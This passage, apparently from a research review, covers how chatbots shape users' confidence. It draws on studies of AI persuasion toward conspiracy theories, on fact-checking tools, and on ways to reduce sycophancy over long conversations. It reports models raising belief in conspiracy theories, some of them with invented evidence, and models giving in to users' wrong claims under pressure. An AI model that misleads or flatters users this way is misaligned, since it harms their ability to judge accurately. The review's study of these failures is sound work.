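When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a later experiment, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate information, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. Arguments against the theory still lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before, so the instruction mainly made the chatbot less persuasive when it argued for the theory.

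Part of the improvement came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In these conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the others, it must have risen by about 8 points (calculated). On these figures, the model's failure to comply explains a little under half of the improvement, although Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to it. The rest came from weaker persuasion when the model did argue for the theory.

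A model given the accuracy instruction can still mislead with true facts, as the factual bots did in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points with the instruction, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments without it.

Corrections worked better. People who read a correction of the chatbot's false claims right after the conversation typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But only someone who knows which claims were false can write a correction, and an ordinary chat has no such person. The participants started out unsure, so the result may not hold for people who are already convinced.

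The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build this kind of restriction into a model, but the other three models lacked it.

A chatbot can also show only the evidence, without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. Search results and extracts from the evidence did not make people overrely on the AI, but adding its verdict and confidence score did. Leaving these out looks like a real gain in calibration, because people kept the useful information and lost only the part they tended to copy. Showing only the evidence would help less if the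 chatbot chose it to fit the user's guess.

A model's confidence in an answer depends on how the question presents it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose asking a model to rate its answer as if the user had suggested it. This reduced the expected calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how they measured confidence. However, they had the models rate all four options of each multiple-choice question, and only one option is right, so almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will improve its calibration error. The gain could be much smaller for the answers a model chooses.

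### What the user does with the reply

Users can also check a reply before they believe it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who thought they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent one question from a prepared list and got false advice, for instance that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant's style was either highly conversational or less so. The researchers also varied the fact-checking tool:

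- no tool
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people could click to check the information
- a button that they had to click before going on

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news article (McVerry, 2026), reports that people found false advice more credible when the assistant was more conversational. An icon did not lower their trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the advice. Those people were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option.

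The people who clicked the optional button may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the tool might not have caused all of the effect. A bigger limitation is that all the advice was false, so the experiment can't show whether the buttons would raise trust in true advice, as a good tool should, or simply make people suspicious. Each person also sent only one message, so their confidence had no chance to build up over several turns.

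Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they could check its answers with a web search or another chatbot. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer. This is a problem for any optional checking tool, since the people who most need it may be the least likely to use it. People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not.

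### Giving an estimate first

People can also commit to an estimate before they see the model's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictional AI system rated the defendant's guilt, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. One group saw the rating before making a judgment, and the other judged first. The wrong rating harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before judging.

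That follows partly from the design, since an error can't affect a judgment someone has already made. In a conversation, making an estimate first helps only if it leaves people less swayed by errors after they read the reply. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that come closer to testing this. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, though they still did so too often. In the other, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's. The algorithm was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so this gain can't have come from ignoring it.

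Making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation does not always reduce its influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three ways of doing this all failed. Forming a first answer may also give little protection when people are unsure of it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model still persuaded such people 61% of the time. The figure fell to 21% among people who had been very confident in their first answers and had received feedback showing that the model was unreliable. Such confidence would presumably also make people resist a model that was right.

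Writing down an estimate also helps in a long conversation. A driver who noted "60%" before opening the chat and is 95% sure an hour later can ask what she has learned about the car since. She should probably note only the number, because writing a defence of her guess could make her surer, as in the experiment by Heath and Gonzalez.

### Looking for counterevidence

The clearest improvement in people's calibration comes from *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), in which 241 people predicted strangers' incomes from short profiles. Before rating their confidence, one group had to say which features of the profile might favour the opposite prediction, and the most likely reason they could be wrong. This group had a lower expected calibration error and was more accurate than people who got no such prompt. The share of overconfident answers did not fall significantly, so a general loss of confidence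 is unlikely to explain the result.

Another group bet small sums on their answers. They also became more accurate, but were no better calibrated than people who did nothing special.

The exercise of considering the opposite was hard work, and people tended to like it less than the other methods. They also couldn't tell that it had helped. People who had used none of the methods rated their own confidence as more appropriate, although their calibration was the worst. Users are therefore unlikely to do the exercise unprompted.

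No AI took part in that experiment. In a follow-up, 117 people made the same kind of prediction with an AI's advice, and the researchers used immediate feedback to train some of them to calibrate their confidence. Immediate feedback also weakened the drift towards an AI's confidence in the experiment by Li and colleagues. In the follow-up, the training made people less likely to reject good advice, but no less likely to accept bad advice. Such training can also backfire when the AI's confidence is misleading, because trained people more often sided with whoever was more confident. They made more errors when the AI was confident but wrong, or hesitant but right.

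A chatbot could ask such questions itself. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its advice when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Written explanations produced no significant improvement. A chatbot that asks the driver what else could make the noise might therefore help her more than one that explains why the bearing might be the cause. Neither experiment tested whether the benefit lasts over many turns.

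### What the history carries forward

Earlier messages can sustain a false belief even when the latest reply is careful. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), five models gave in to users on medical questions in 6.99% of multi-turn replies and 2.53% of single-turn replies. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both.

An instruction at the start of a conversation can reduce sycophantic failures, but those that remain still tend to come late. *FIGS* (2026) tested models over five user turns. An AI judge cited about 1,400 sycophantic failures with the baseline prompt and fewer than 300 with a prompt that stressed facts. The last two replies contained 57% of the failures with the baseline prompt and 63% with the factual prompt, which suggests that repeating the instruction later might help.

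In a small pilot, *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared three conditions: periodic grounding (repeated prompts for the chatbot to stay with what the evidence supports), a single safety instruction, and no intervention. Each of nine simulated users had one 12-turn conversation with the chatbot under each condition, 27 in all. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 then scored how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's unsupported belief, on a scale from −1 to 4.

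Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Its score was 0.03 points lower than the single instruction's, a difference that could easily be chance. The pilot therefore gives no good reason to prefer repetition, although the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.2 points.

The judges did not see the instructions, but they may have noticed the style those instructions produced. A simple classifier identified which of the three versions of the chatbot had produced a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The scores also measure what the chatbot endorsed, not how sure anyone became. The pilot shows less endorsement of unsupported beliefs, but it does not show better calibration, because every belief was unsupported and a chatbot that had become reluctant to confirm anything would have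 scored just as well.

### Starting again with a fresh context

If the conversation history causes the unwarranted confidence, the simplest remedy is to remove it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven open models on 500 questions from each of two collections. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, and Shnaidman then tried various ways of reversing the effect. A model counted as restored on a collection if its accuracy and its probabilities returned almost exactly to what they had been without the pressure.

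| Attempted repair | Restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| Give a system-level instruction to reset | 2 |
| Ask the model to verify its answer | 3 |
| Replace the history with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Replace it with a reconstruction of the facts | 12 |
| Delete the history | 14 |

The standard for success was strict, so some of the failures were slight. On one collection, pressure raised the probability that Qwen2.5 7B gave the wrong answer from 9.6% to 92.6%, and a request to ignore the pressure brought it back to 10.7%. Mistral 7B failed by much more on the other collection, where the probability rose from 9.1% to 91.5% and was still 75.0% after the same request.

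Deleting only part of the conversation history left much of its harmful effect. In the five worst cases, the history added an average of 46 percentage points to the wrong answer's probability even when the model was asked to ignore it. With all but the mildest pressure removed, the history still added 28 points.

Deletion's perfect score is unsurprising because a model without the history receives almost the same text as one that never had it. Deletion restores the model's original calibration, whether good or bad. This helped in Shnaidman's test because the user was always wrong. But if the driver had correctly told the chatbot that it had misread her description, deletion would have removed her correction. ConfChat has a similar drawback because it favours the model's first answer.

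Making models less deferential to users could also weaken their ability to use new information. Shapira and colleagues found that the internal components behind deference also matter for how a model uses new information in general.

Adding good evidence avoids this trade-off. When Shnaidman kept the whole history but supplied trusted evidence, average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. The higher figure is an upper limit because the evidence came from the collections' own answers or reference material. Like the corrections in the conspiracy experiments, this evidence depended on someone already knowing the truth.

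One compromise is to keep the user's messages and remove the model's. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined 150 real conversations and found that a model's earlier replies interfered with later ones in about 14% of turns, most often because the model stuck to an earlier reply after the user had tried to correct it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites evidence that omitting those replies recovers much of the accuracy that models lose over many turns. Removing them would also weaken the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, which was the strongest influence in the logs that *The Dynamics of Delusion* analysed. However, the user's overconfident messages would remain, and Shnaidman's experiment can't show which side's messages did more harm.

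Opening a new chat may not remove all earlier context, because some products store a profile of the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that such profiles made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini more sycophantic, but simulated past conversations made GPT-5.1 less so.

A user can imitate the reconstruction method by hand. The driver could turn off the chatbot's memory, open a new chat and list only what she has observed: the hum gets louder with speed, it changes in left turns, and nobody has inspected the wheel. She would not mention that she suspects the bearing or that the chatbot agreed with her, though starting a new chat won't reset her own confidence.
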